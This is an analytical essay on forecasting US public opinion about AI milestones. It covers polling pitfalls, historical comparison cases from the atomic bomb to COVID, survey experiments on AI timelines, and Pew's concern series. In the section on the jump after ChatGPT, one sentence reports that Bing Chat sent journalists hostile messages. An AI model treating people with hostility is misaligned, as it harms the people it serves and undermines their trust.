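The US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 led pollsters to ask voters which issues mattered most to them. The results are a good test of AI's salience if AI was a possible answer. In February, for example, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters to choose the most important of eight issues (*Questions*, 2026): the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. AI was not an option, so the poll does not measure its salience.

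At least two of the October polls listed AI as an issue. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican ones. AP-NORC's October poll, summarised in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), found that 35% placed AI among the most important issues.

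It is less clear what voters were responding to in the other polls. Gallup's poll included the construction of data centers, which voters may judge separately from AI itself. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that climate change came last of Gallup's 11 issues at 29%, one point below the figure EconoTimes gives for data centers. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. A September poll by Emerson listed AI regulation, which ranked immediately after immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. The Center Square, a news service, had voters choose three issues from a list of 21. Rowland (2026), in *Poll*, gives no figure for AI and does not say whether it was on the list, so we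 can't infer anything from its absence from the results.

| Poll | What voters did | Was AI an option? | Result for AI | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Rated each issue; share calling it one of the most important | Yes | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Pew, 28 September–4 October, registered voters | Rated 16 issues; share "very important" | Yes | 44% | Economy, 84% |
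| Gallup, 1–19 October, 1,057 registered voters | Rated 11 issues; share "extremely important" | Data-center construction was | 30% for data centers | Economy and healthcare, 50% each |
| Center Square, 5–7 October, 2,527 registered voters | Chose three of 21 issues | Unclear | None reported | Inflation, 46% |
| Pew, 6–12 July, registered voters | Named one issue in their own words | Any answer was possible | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |

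The last row comes from Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026). Pew asked which "one issue" voters would most like candidates for Congress in their district to talk about, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

The gap between opinion and salience is large. In a Quinnipiac poll of 24–27 September that EconoTimes cites, 91% of adults considered guardrails on AI important. In AP-NORC's poll from the same week, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and about two weeks later 35% counted AI among their most important issues. When Pew supplied no list, fewer than 4% named it. These figures can all be accurate, because people must give up more to choose AI in each successive question. They can agree that guardrails are important without giving up anything, but to name AI as the one issue to discuss, they must leave out prices, healthcare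 and a war.

Even in AP-NORC's poll, where 35% called AI one of the most important issues, that answer was fairly easy to give because respondents could choose several issues. The shares for the economy, the cost of living, healthcare, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent chose more than three of these five. The question also had a middle category. *Voters More Worried About Iran War Than Immigration Or Crime* (Malley, 2026) reports that 62% of registered voters called the war one of the most important issues and another 31% called it important but not one of the most important. Some respondents outside AI's 35% presumably thought it important too.

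Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the public was very concerned about AI's role in the economy in the October survey, slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs. Yet AI was in the lower half of the voting issues. It probably ranked lower because war and prices were taking up so much attention at the time. The share very concerned about gas and energy prices had risen from 43% in January to 74% in October. If a milestone arrives during a crisis like this, people may come to care more about AI without moving it up the ranking. Asking people to rate each issue separately could detect the change, while asking them to name a single issue would probably miss it.

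### How a poll can show a change that did not happen

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. AI Impacts' list contains a possible example from July 2023. In an Ipsos poll about companies' voluntary safety promises, 48% agreed with "I trust these tech companies to keep their commitment to responsibly develop AI". In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, 82% agreed that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". The statements are not exact opposites and the samples differed, so agreement bias may explain only part of the overlap. But when Ipsos had asked a month earlier whether people trusted the groups developing AI to do so responsibly, only 15% did.

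A pollster can estimate the bias by giving random halves of the sample opposite statements. Suppose a share *a* agrees with anything, and a share *p* of the rest believes the first statement. Then agreement with the two statements is

A = a + (1 − a)p and B = a + (1 − a)(1 − p), so A + B = 1 + a.

If 49% agree with one statement and 66% with its opposite, the total is 115%, so *a* is 15%. Solving for *p* gives (0.49 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 40%. This assumes that everyone answers and nobody disagrees automatically. The bias roughly cancels out in a before-and-after comparison if the wording stays the same. It matters much more if the forecast uses a fixed threshold such as "most Americans agree", because here it raised measured agreement from 40% to 49%.

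A second problem is how surveys count people who have no opinion. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% for "not sure". Excluding the unsure raises "too quickly" to 63 / 84, or 75%. AP-NORC's three answers in the autumn add up to 99%, so hardly anyone in its results was unsure. Comparing Pew's 63% with AP-NORC's 64% suggests that opinion barely moved over seven months that included the Hugging Face break-in, while using 75% for Pew suggests that alarm fell by 11 points. Neither comparison is reliable, because we don't know how Pew's unsure respondents would have answered without that option.

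According to the notes to its June 2026 AI survey, Pew Research Center (2026) counts telephone respondents who say they don't know as "no answer", except on questions that offered "not sure" as an option. Uncertainty can easily disappear from the results this way, so a forecaster comparing two questions from the same organisation should check whether both offered "not sure".

Changes in wording can have an even larger effect. On 3 April 2023, YouGov found 69% support for a six-month pause on some AI development, after respondents had read a message in favour of one. Eight days later, a follow-up with some modified questions found 58% support. A forecaster who ignored the modifications would have reported an 11-point drop in support.

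The number of answer options also affects poll results. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite errors. In a two-option Fox question in December 2025, eight in ten chose caution. Neither poll had an option for people content with the present pace, and many of them probably chose caution, so neither figure is evidence that concern was higher in 2025 than in AP-NORC's 2026 poll.

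The fourth problem is who answers the survey. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026), Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis ran the same Sentience Institute survey on two groups of Americans in November and December 2024. One group was 1,099 adults from Ipsos and other large survey panels, chosen to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other was 1,510 adults recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, the site that also supplied participants for Jones and Bergen's Turing test study.

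| | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Have had a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 22% | 36% |

The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. Some of those differences may be small, since samples this large can make even small differences statistically significant. But a nine-point gap on a proposed ban could determine whether a forecast of majority support looks safe or doubtful. Prolific's respondents were also more educated and more liberal.

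Adjusting for these characteristics did not remove the differences. For moral concern about AI, the factors in the researchers' model accounted for only 4.3% of the gap between the groups. People who join Prolific seem to differ from other Americans in ways the survey did not record. The Ipsos sample matched the census more closely, but it is an imperfect standard because it also came from people who had joined survey panels.

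A change of sample could have reversed the trend on the ban question. In the Ipsos series, support rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. If the researchers had switched to Prolific in 2024, they would have recorded a fall from 62% to 57%. They also leave "no opinion" out of their agreement figures, so if a fifth of the Ipsos sample had no opinion on the ban, 66% would mean about 53% of everyone asked.

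### Choosing a measure

- Pick the layer before the poll. A forecast of distress needs a question about worry in daily life, and a forecast of electoral trouble needs one about how people will vote.
- Look for at least three earlier readings with the same wording, answer options and kind of sample. Gallup's drop and recovery would be invisible with only two.
- Match the timing to the reaction. A yearly poll can follow a slow loss of trust, but a scare lasting three weeks calls for a weekly question.
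- For salience, get the full list of issues and check that it stayed the same. The Center Square's list grew from 19 issues in March to 21 in October.
- Write down how the pollster treats people who are unsure, and use the same rule on both dates.
- Work out the smallest change the poll could detect. AP-NORC's October election poll had a margin of error of 3.9 points. For the difference between two such polls, the margin is √(3.9² + 3.9²), or about 5.5 points, so the five-point rise in worry from the earlier worked example could be chance. The forecaster would need larger samples, more polls or a higher threshold.

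## Choosing comparison cases from past technologies

Once a forecaster has a poll question and knows how the answers were changing before the milestone, they can use past events to estimate how much the answers might change afterwards. A comparison case is a past event similar enough to a milestone to inform a forecast about it, and a set of such cases is a reference class. The simplest way to use a reference class is to count how many of its cases had the outcome in question. If three of twelve similar events led to widespread alarm, 25% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one will, and the forecaster can then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new event.

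The count depends on how the forecaster found the twelve events. Most people start from reactions they remember, and they remember alarm better than indifference. Suppose two in ten events caused alarm, and they recall 90% of the alarming events but only 20% of the quiet ones. For every ten events, they will recall on average 1.8 alarming ones and 1.6 quiet ones, so the rate of alarm will appear to be 1.8 / 3.4, or 53%, instead of 20%.

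To avoid this, a forecaster should choose cases by features of the event before looking at the reaction, and keep the cases where little happened. Five features seem likely to matter for AI:

- Visibility: how many people learn of the event.
- Suddenness: whether it arrives within days or over years.
- Personal harm: whether people think it could soon hurt them or their families.
- Personal benefit: whether they can picture themselves or someone they know gaining from it.
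- A target within reach: whether there is a building, company, budget or law that people who object can do something about.

A rule for choosing comparison cases might be "a new technical capability that made national front pages on a known date". The right rule also depends on the reaction being forecast. Someone forecasting protest would want to include machine-breaking, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, while someone forecasting a loss of purpose would want to include Deep Blue's victory at chess and AlphaGo's at Go.

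The atomic bomb, Sputnik, the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and the cloning of Dolly the sheep all meet the front-page rule, and pollsters asked about each within about a year. They are still a biased sample, because pollsters rarely ask about events that people aren't discussing.

### The atomic bomb

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. Gallup (2005) dates its first poll on the bombings to 10–15 August, when 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. Another Gallup article says the poll took place after Japan's emperor had announced the surrender, and suggests that this timing explains the high approval. If the dates in the 2005 article are right, most of the interviews took place before the announcement, although Japan's offer to surrender was already in the news.

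People can approve of a weapon and still be frightened of it. The best early evidence on fear comes from a 1946 study planned by a committee of the Social Science Research Council. Interviewers questioned Americans in June and August, around the time of the Navy's test explosions at Bikini Atoll. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Almost everyone who knew of the bomb understood that it was enormously destructive, yet half said they were not at all worried about it and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

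Of the people who were not worried about the bomb, only one in seven explained this by saying that it posed no threat, for example because no other country could build one. Most gave reasons that would apply to almost any distant problem: they could do nothing about it, they were busy, or it was a matter for the government and the scientists. One man said he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had no need to worry.

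Many people also said that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, which ought to have disturbed them. Yet they argued that the bomb made peace easier to keep because other countries were afraid to provoke the United States. They accepted that the bomb would spread without changing the rest of their thinking. Someone told that superintelligence is five years away could likewise agree and carry on as before.

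The study has no comparable figure from August 1945, so it cannot show whether fear rose and then faded or was never widespread. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they were afraid. It seems clear that awareness lasted at least a year without widespread worry. Eberhart thought the calm depended on the danger being remote, and expected a strong reaction to any threatening incident involving the bomb.

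Approval of the bombings changed much more slowly. It had fallen to 53% by 1990, and in 2015 a Pew Research Center survey found that 56% considered the bombings justified. A forecaster who looked only at the first year would have missed most of the change, but a shift measured over 45 years is hard to call a reaction to the event.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on American opinion. According to another NASA history, an informal analysis by the United States Information Agency within two weeks of the launch reported near-hysteria in the United States and a severe blow to American prestige.

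Polls from the period show much milder concern. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, presented them at a Washington seminar a year later, and *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records his findings. In a survey by the Opinion Research Corporation, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took about three months longer than that. Gallup found that only about half of people were surprised by Sputnik and 60% expected the next great advance to be American.

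Michael concluded that any trauma over Sputnik had occurred in Washington. The *New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three, and he thought the *Sentinel*'s coverage was closer to how most Americans reacted. Officials judged the public mood from the amount of news coverage. The space historian Roger Launius told *Scientific American* much the same thing about the public. At President Eisenhower's news conference the following week, reporters asked a couple of questions about Sputnik and moved on to the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock.

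Michael's evidence has gaps. Several of the polls covered only one city or state, and the journalist Samuel Lubell heard misgivings from people in New Jersey who seemed unconcerned. Although nearly half of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample thought their country was behind, the 13% figure is hard to reconcile with near-hysteria.

People also learned less than the coverage might suggest. RussianSpaceWeb reports that under half of American adults had heard of satellites in mid-1957 and over 90% had a year later. But in Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was before Sputnik's launch, and Michael reported little change afterwards.

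No poll series shows how long public concern lasted. The official reaction lasted for years, as the US government created new agencies and spent more on aerospace and scientific education. The launch of a second Soviet satellite in November and the explosion of the American Vanguard rocket on its launch pad in December helped sustain this reaction. Someone who correctly predicted in 1957 that the public would not panic would have been badly wrong to infer that little would follow. When an AI milestone worries governments, their budgets and bills may be better measures of the reaction than a national poll.

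### The first IVF birth

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans had said that producing test-tube babies was against God's will.

Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults on 4–7 August, less than two weeks after the birth. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (2003) reports that 93% had heard of it, 60% favoured the procedure, and 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one. The original tables, reprinted in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), put opposition at 27%. Even among people who had been to church in the past week, supporters outnumbered opponents 51% to 35%.

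Gallup's wording probably increased support for IVF. It told respondents that some people opposed the operation as "not natural" while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child. In the same week, Harris asked 1,501 women whether they approved, without giving these reasons, and found 52% in favour, 24% against and 24% unsure. Support was also conditional. In the Harris survey, 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22% would extend it to single women in the same position, and 63% wanted to prohibit its use until further testing had shown its effect on birth defects.

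IVF had an obvious group of beneficiaries. In the Harris survey, 28% of women had tried unsuccessfully for a year to become pregnant or had heard from a doctor that they would have difficulty. Many others must have known someone in that position. The birth of a healthy baby also answered one of the main objections, that the procedure might produce an abnormal child. The 1969 and 1978 polls used different questions, so they cannot show how many people changed their minds because of the birth.

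Public approval of IVF lasted. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found in May 2024 that 82% of Americans considered it morally acceptable. But opponents did affect research. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* notes that American federal money for such research was still unavailable some forty years later. The public had never been keen on paying for it. In the Harris survey, half the women opposed federal funding and 42% supported it.

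### Dolly the sheep

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland presented Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Pollsters immediately asked Americans about human cloning, although nobody had cloned a person. *Nine in 10 Americans Oppose Human Cloning* (Carroll, 2001) reports that in one poll that month, 87% said human cloning would be bad for humanity and 88% called it morally wrong. CNN/Time's *America* (1997) found that 69% were scared of the possibility, 74% thought it was against God's will, and 7% would clone themselves if given the chance.

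Public opinion on cloning has hardly moved since 2001. In Gallup's yearly series, 7% of respondents considered human cloning morally acceptable in 2001, 16% at the peak in 2018, and 9% in May 2026. Acceptance of animal cloning fell from 31% to 27% over the same period, even though cloned animals have existed for three decades. Cloning is therefore a useful exception to the idea that the public gets used to every new technology.

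The moral judgement lasted, but the surveys do not show whether the fear did, because Gallup's yearly question does not cover it. People also give up very little by disapproving of human cloning. Few want a clone for themselves, and no cloned person exists to make them reconsider. By 2017 more than 40 countries had formally banned human cloning, according to Pew Research Center's *20 years after Dolly the sheep’s debut, Americans remain skeptical of cloning* (2017), though the United States had no federal ban.

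Who stands to benefit may explain much of the difference between public reactions to cloning and to IVF. When Gallup asked about particular uses of cloning, 59% favoured cloning human organs for transplants, 15% favoured cloning pets, and 8% favoured cloning designed to produce a human being. An AI system that cures a disease could therefore provoke quite a different reaction from one that a company merely calls superintelligent, even if the two were equally capable.

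### The panic of 1938

Newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over Orson Welles' radio adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, which makes it a weak comparison case for the arrival of a superior intelligence. CBS broadcast the adaptation on 30 October 1938, presenting a Martian invasion partly as a series of news bulletins, and the next day's newspapers reported panic across the country.

Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in a 2013 *Slate* article that the *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast had not caused a mass panic. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* quotes them calling the supposed panic "so tiny as to be practically immeasurable". A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that evening and found only 2% listening to the programme. Star Tribune's *War of the Worlds* recounts that reporters at the *Long Island Daily Press* also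 called 50 people. Four had the programme on, and none of them were upset. In Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth*, the media historian W. Joseph Campbell adds that newspapers dropped the story within a day or two, and that the broadcast led to none of the deaths or serious injuries that would be expected from a real mass panic.

A broadcast with a 2% rating could still have frightened many people. The United States had about 130 million people, so 2% would be 2.6 million listeners. If a tenth of them were badly scared, that would be 260,000 people, enough to supply newspapers with anecdotes for weeks but only 0.2% of the population. A forecaster predicting "panic" would need to specify which of these numbers they are predicting.

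The story of mass panic over the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast lasted partly because the psychologist Hadley Cantril gave it academic standing in his 1940 book, *The Invasion from Mars*. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) reconstructs his bitter dispute with the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld over credit for the book. But Cantril found panic among only a small percentage of people, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013).

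Pooley and Socolow's explanation for the coverage is weaker than their case against the panic. They argue that newspapers were losing advertising to radio and wanted to discredit it. Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the Skies* (2013) replies that this conflict was largely over by 1938, and that editors probably ran the story because it was a great story. CBS had good reason to welcome evidence that few people had listened. But the ratings call came before there was a scandal to play down, so it is better evidence than either side's later account.

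The same check applies to reports about AI. A report that an audience booed a speaker, or that users of a chatbot are in despair, shows only that some people reacted. Before adding such a report to a reference class as a case of public alarm, a forecaster should look for data on how many people were exposed and what share reacted.

### Repeated technology panics

Some alarms do spread widely. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by the psychologist Amy Orben, describes a pattern in worries about radio, television, video games and social media. A new technology becomes popular, often among children, and people worry that it is changing them. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no settled theory, so they begin again with basic questions, such as whether more use goes with worse health. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology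 becomes popular and attention moves to it.

Orben cites, for example, a 1941 study in which the paediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Hardly anyone now worries about radio dramas, and readers may conclude that today's fears about AI will come to seem quaint too.

In Orben's cycle, alarm about a device can fade because people have moved on to a newer one, whether or not the old one did harm. Some early alarms were also correct. After workers making a lead additive for petrol died in 1924, several American cities banned leaded petrol, but a federal committee found no grounds for prohibition and sales resumed. It took another seventy years to remove leaded petrol from American roads. Whether alarm about AI is justified depends on evidence about AI, and a list of past mistakes can at most show that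 people sometimes worry too early.

The cycle also cannot show how often new technologies cause panics, because Orben set out to explain panics and so covers only technologies that caused concern. It is more useful for predicting what a panic would look like: an early focus on children, political demands for research, and research that is slow to produce answers. It may be less useful for predicting how a panic about AI would end, because chatbots keep changing under the same names, and each new version can revive the worry before a different technology replaces them.

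### What made COVID different

Herd's argument for a sudden turn in attitudes to AI relies on a comparison with COVID, when Americans changed their behaviour within weeks. The World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and California ordered its residents to stay at home eight days later. People may have changed so quickly because they were in personal danger, saw new counts of cases and deaths every day, and had orders from their governments.

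In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson tried to separate the effect of COVID restrictions from that of people's own decisions to stay away from businesses. They used mobile-phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses and compared places in the same commuting area that were under different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. People began staying away before the orders took effect, responded strongly to the number of COVID deaths reported in their county, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones.

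Personal danger and local counts therefore seem to have mattered much more than lockdown orders. The study may somewhat understate the effect of orders, since a lockdown in one county can frighten people in the next. It also measures behaviour rather than belief.

Most AI milestones share none of these features. A record test score endangers nobody, and an announcement of AGI produces no daily count for people to follow. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 caused real damage but gave ordinary people no reason to change their plans. Large layoffs are more similar, because people can see colleagues lose jobs and follow unemployment figures, but those figures usually come out monthly and each person can hope that their own occupation is safe. The closest match would be a continuing disaster, such as an AI-assisted epidemic or repeated attacks on hospitals and power grids, with casualties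 rising in places people know.

This weakens Herd's comparison but doesn't refute the prediction that alarm could spread from person to person. In March 2020, someone worried about Covid could point a doubtful friend to deaths in their own county. Someone worried about an AI agent would have to persuade the friend that the agent's behaviour implied a future danger, and the public response to the atomic bomb suggests that this is hard. Americans had seen what the bomb did to two cities, but a year later half of them were not worried about it at all.

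### Coding the cases

The table codes each event from the point of view of ordinary Americans at the time. Ideally, coders would work from descriptions of the events that leave out how people reacted. The person who assigned these codes knew the outcomes, so the codes illustrate the method but cannot test it.

| Case | Visible? | Sudden? | Personal harm? | Personal benefit? | Target within reach? | Reaction |
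|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes, 98% aware in 1946 | Yes | Severe but remote | Yes, if it ended the war | Hardly any | High approval; a quarter worried a year later |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Indirect | None | Budgets and schools, mainly for officials | Mild public concern; large official response |
| First IVF birth, 1978 | Yes, 93% aware | Yes | None for most people | Yes, for infertile couples | Research funding | Majority approval within two weeks |
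| Dolly, 1997 | Yes, judging by coverage | Yes | None | Little | Laws against human cloning | Strong disapproval for three decades |
| *War of the Worlds*, 1938 | No, about 2% listening | Yes | Feared for an hour | None | The network | Some fear; no sign of mass panic |
| COVID, 2020 | Yes | Over weeks | Yes, with daily counts | None | Own behaviour and local rules | Rapid change in behaviour |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, which allow 32 combinations even if each is coded only as yes or no. All the cases except COVID arrived within days, so suddenness alone evidently does not produce mass alarm. Daily behaviour changed quickly and substantially in only one case, which involved immediate personal harm. Approval of a new technique was clearest where it offered a benefit that people could imagine wanting.

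A forecaster can use the table by coding the planned milestone and then finding the nearest row. A company's announcement of AGI would be visible and sudden, with no immediate injury and only a vague benefit, so its nearest row is Sputnik. The important difference is that many Americans now live near a data center or a proposed site for one, whereas few in 1957 lived near anything they could blame for a Soviet satellite.

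## Estimating how far a milestone moves public opinion

In the worked example, worry about AI had a 15% chance of rising by five points in an ordinary year and a 45% chance if most adults heard about the milestone. Past technologies can suggest what kind of reaction to expect, but a forecaster needs evidence on how much news about AI changes opinion to choose a figure like 45%.

Evidence on how far a milestone moves public opinion comes mainly from two methods. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group different information. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is the effect of the information. In a before-and-after comparison, a pollster asks the same question before and after an event and uses the earlier answers to estimate what people would have thought without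 it.

An experiment can show what caused a change in opinion, but participants usually react to a paragraph on a screen rather than a real milestone. Comparing polls from before and after a real milestone measures its effect together with the effects of everything else that happened between the polls.

### Telling people that AI is close

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether an early date for powerful AI alarms people more than a distant one (*The Journal of Politics*; abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing, each with a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060). The control group read no forecast.

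All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. People who read a forecast expected automation at most slightly sooner than the control group did. Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, concern about technological unemployment was higher than in the control group, but support for the policies was not.

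UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the increase in concern "modest" and gives no figure for it. The sample size allows a rough check on what the study could have detected. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(0.25/610 + 0.25/610) = 0.056, or 5.6 points.

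The study could therefore easily have missed a real effect of three or four points, but almost certainly not one of fifteen.

Oddly, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim about the next two years. The result could also be due to chance. With three forecasts and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the risk of at least one is up to about 14%. The university's announcement states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but this doesn't fit the abstract or the announcement's own account of the 2060 result.

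These results suggest that a change in expert forecasts alone will not change public opinion much. If the head of an AI company announces that AGI will arrive in 2028 instead of 2032, a forecaster should expect little new worry and even less new demand for policy.

Information may have a larger effect when it is more personally relevant. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in particular occupations were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. A nurse may ignore a predicted date for AI in general but pay attention to the probability that nurses will lose their jobs. The two studies differ in other ways too, so personal relevance is only a plausible explanation for their different results.

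### Reading about an event and living through it

There is reason to expect that living through a real milestone would change people's opinions more than reading a forecast of it in an experiment. Participants read one paragraph from a stranger, may not believe it, and have probably forgotten it by the evening. A real milestone could be in the news for weeks, and people would also see how their friends, employers and politicians responded.

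However, everyone in a treatment group sees the text, while many people never hear of a real milestone. If reading about it raises worry by four points and only half the country hears of it, the national increase is two points. An experiment can therefore overstate how many people notice a milestone, even when it understates the effect on those who do.

Experiments that let people use AI come somewhat closer to the conditions of a real milestone. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of a sample of 1,041 working-age British adults try generative AI. Those who tried it felt no more at risk from it and became more positive about it, but they also supported more progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. If a milestone arrives as a product that people can try, using it may reassure them about the technology while also changing their politics.

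Some experiments find much larger effects, but the size depends on what they compared. In one described by ScienceBlog, 1,202 British participants imagined a future where AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who imagined job losses reported much less trust in democratic institutions than those who imagined gains, and the researchers classed the effect as "very large". The experiment had no group that imagined neither future, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from imagined gains raising trust.

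Psychologists have also tried to forecast reactions to the discovery of alien life. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018) asked 501 people online to write about how they, and humanity as a whole, would react if scientists announced the discovery of alien microbes. Another 256 people responded to real newspaper stories about either the 1996 claim that a Martian meteorite contained fossil microbes or the creation of synthetic life in a laboratory. The researchers used software to count words expressing positive or negative feelings, reward or risk in these responses and in news coverage of past announcements.

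Positive words outnumbered negative ones in the imagined reactions, in the responses to the meteorite story, and in the news coverage. Across the studies, the gap was nearly one standard deviation, which is large. This somewhat supports using imagined reactions to predict whether people will welcome an event.

The study gives weaker support for predicting how strong people's feelings will be. Different people did the imagining and the reading, so the study could not check whether anyone predicted their own reaction correctly. People also tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect their feelings, which is called impact bias. In addition, the people who read about the meteorite were responding to an old and disputed claim, and the discovery of microbes does not threaten anyone's job, as advanced AI might.

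People in the study expected their own reaction to be more positive than humanity's, and this finding may apply more directly to AI. If it does, a poll asking "How will people react to AGI?" will get more negative answers than one asking "How will you react?", and writers who predict mass panic may also be too pessimistic about how other people will react.

### The jump after ChatGPT

The best-known before-and-after evidence on AI comes from Pew Research Center, which asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series.

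| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 (different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share who were more concerned rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. The later survey had 11,201 respondents and a margin of error of 1.4 points, according to Pew Research Center (2023). The Pew Research Center notes on the December survey give the same margin for its 11,004 respondents. The margin for the difference is

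√(1.4² + 1.4²) = 2.0 points,

so the real increase was probably between 12 and 16 points. Chance did not produce it.

Pew's December survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the 14-point rise in concern that followed is not a comparison of opinion before and after the release. In December, concern was only one point higher than a year earlier, and even that comparison is doubtful because Pew had changed the wording. If ChatGPT caused the 14-point rise, it did so over the following months, as more people tried it or heard about it.

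In those months, Bing Chat also sent journalists hostile messages, OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. People may have been reacting to the warnings more than to the technology. Some of the increase may have come from general pessimism unrelated to AI.

Greater awareness of AI is another possible cause. The share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33%, but people who had heard more tended to be less concerned. According to figures from Pew's report, reproduced by the news site OODA Loop, concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. If concern within each group had stayed at its December level, the shift towards greater awareness would have slightly lowered the national figure. Awareness could still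 explain the jump if what people were hearing had become more alarming, but the survey question measured only how much they had heard.

A frequent poll might have distinguished among these explanations. The sociologist Jason Jones had been asking Americans every week whether they supported AI development, but he published his last update in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT.

The later readings are at least as informative as the jump. Concern stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, while AI became far more capable. If each advance had worried the public as much as those of 2023 apparently did, concern would have kept rising. Perhaps people formed a view of AI when it first became part of their lives, and most of them saw no reason to revise it after later releases.

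The question could also be missing changes. It records only whether concern exceeds excitement, so a person who is slightly uneasy counts the same as one who is terrified. The stable total also masks large, opposite shifts among age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

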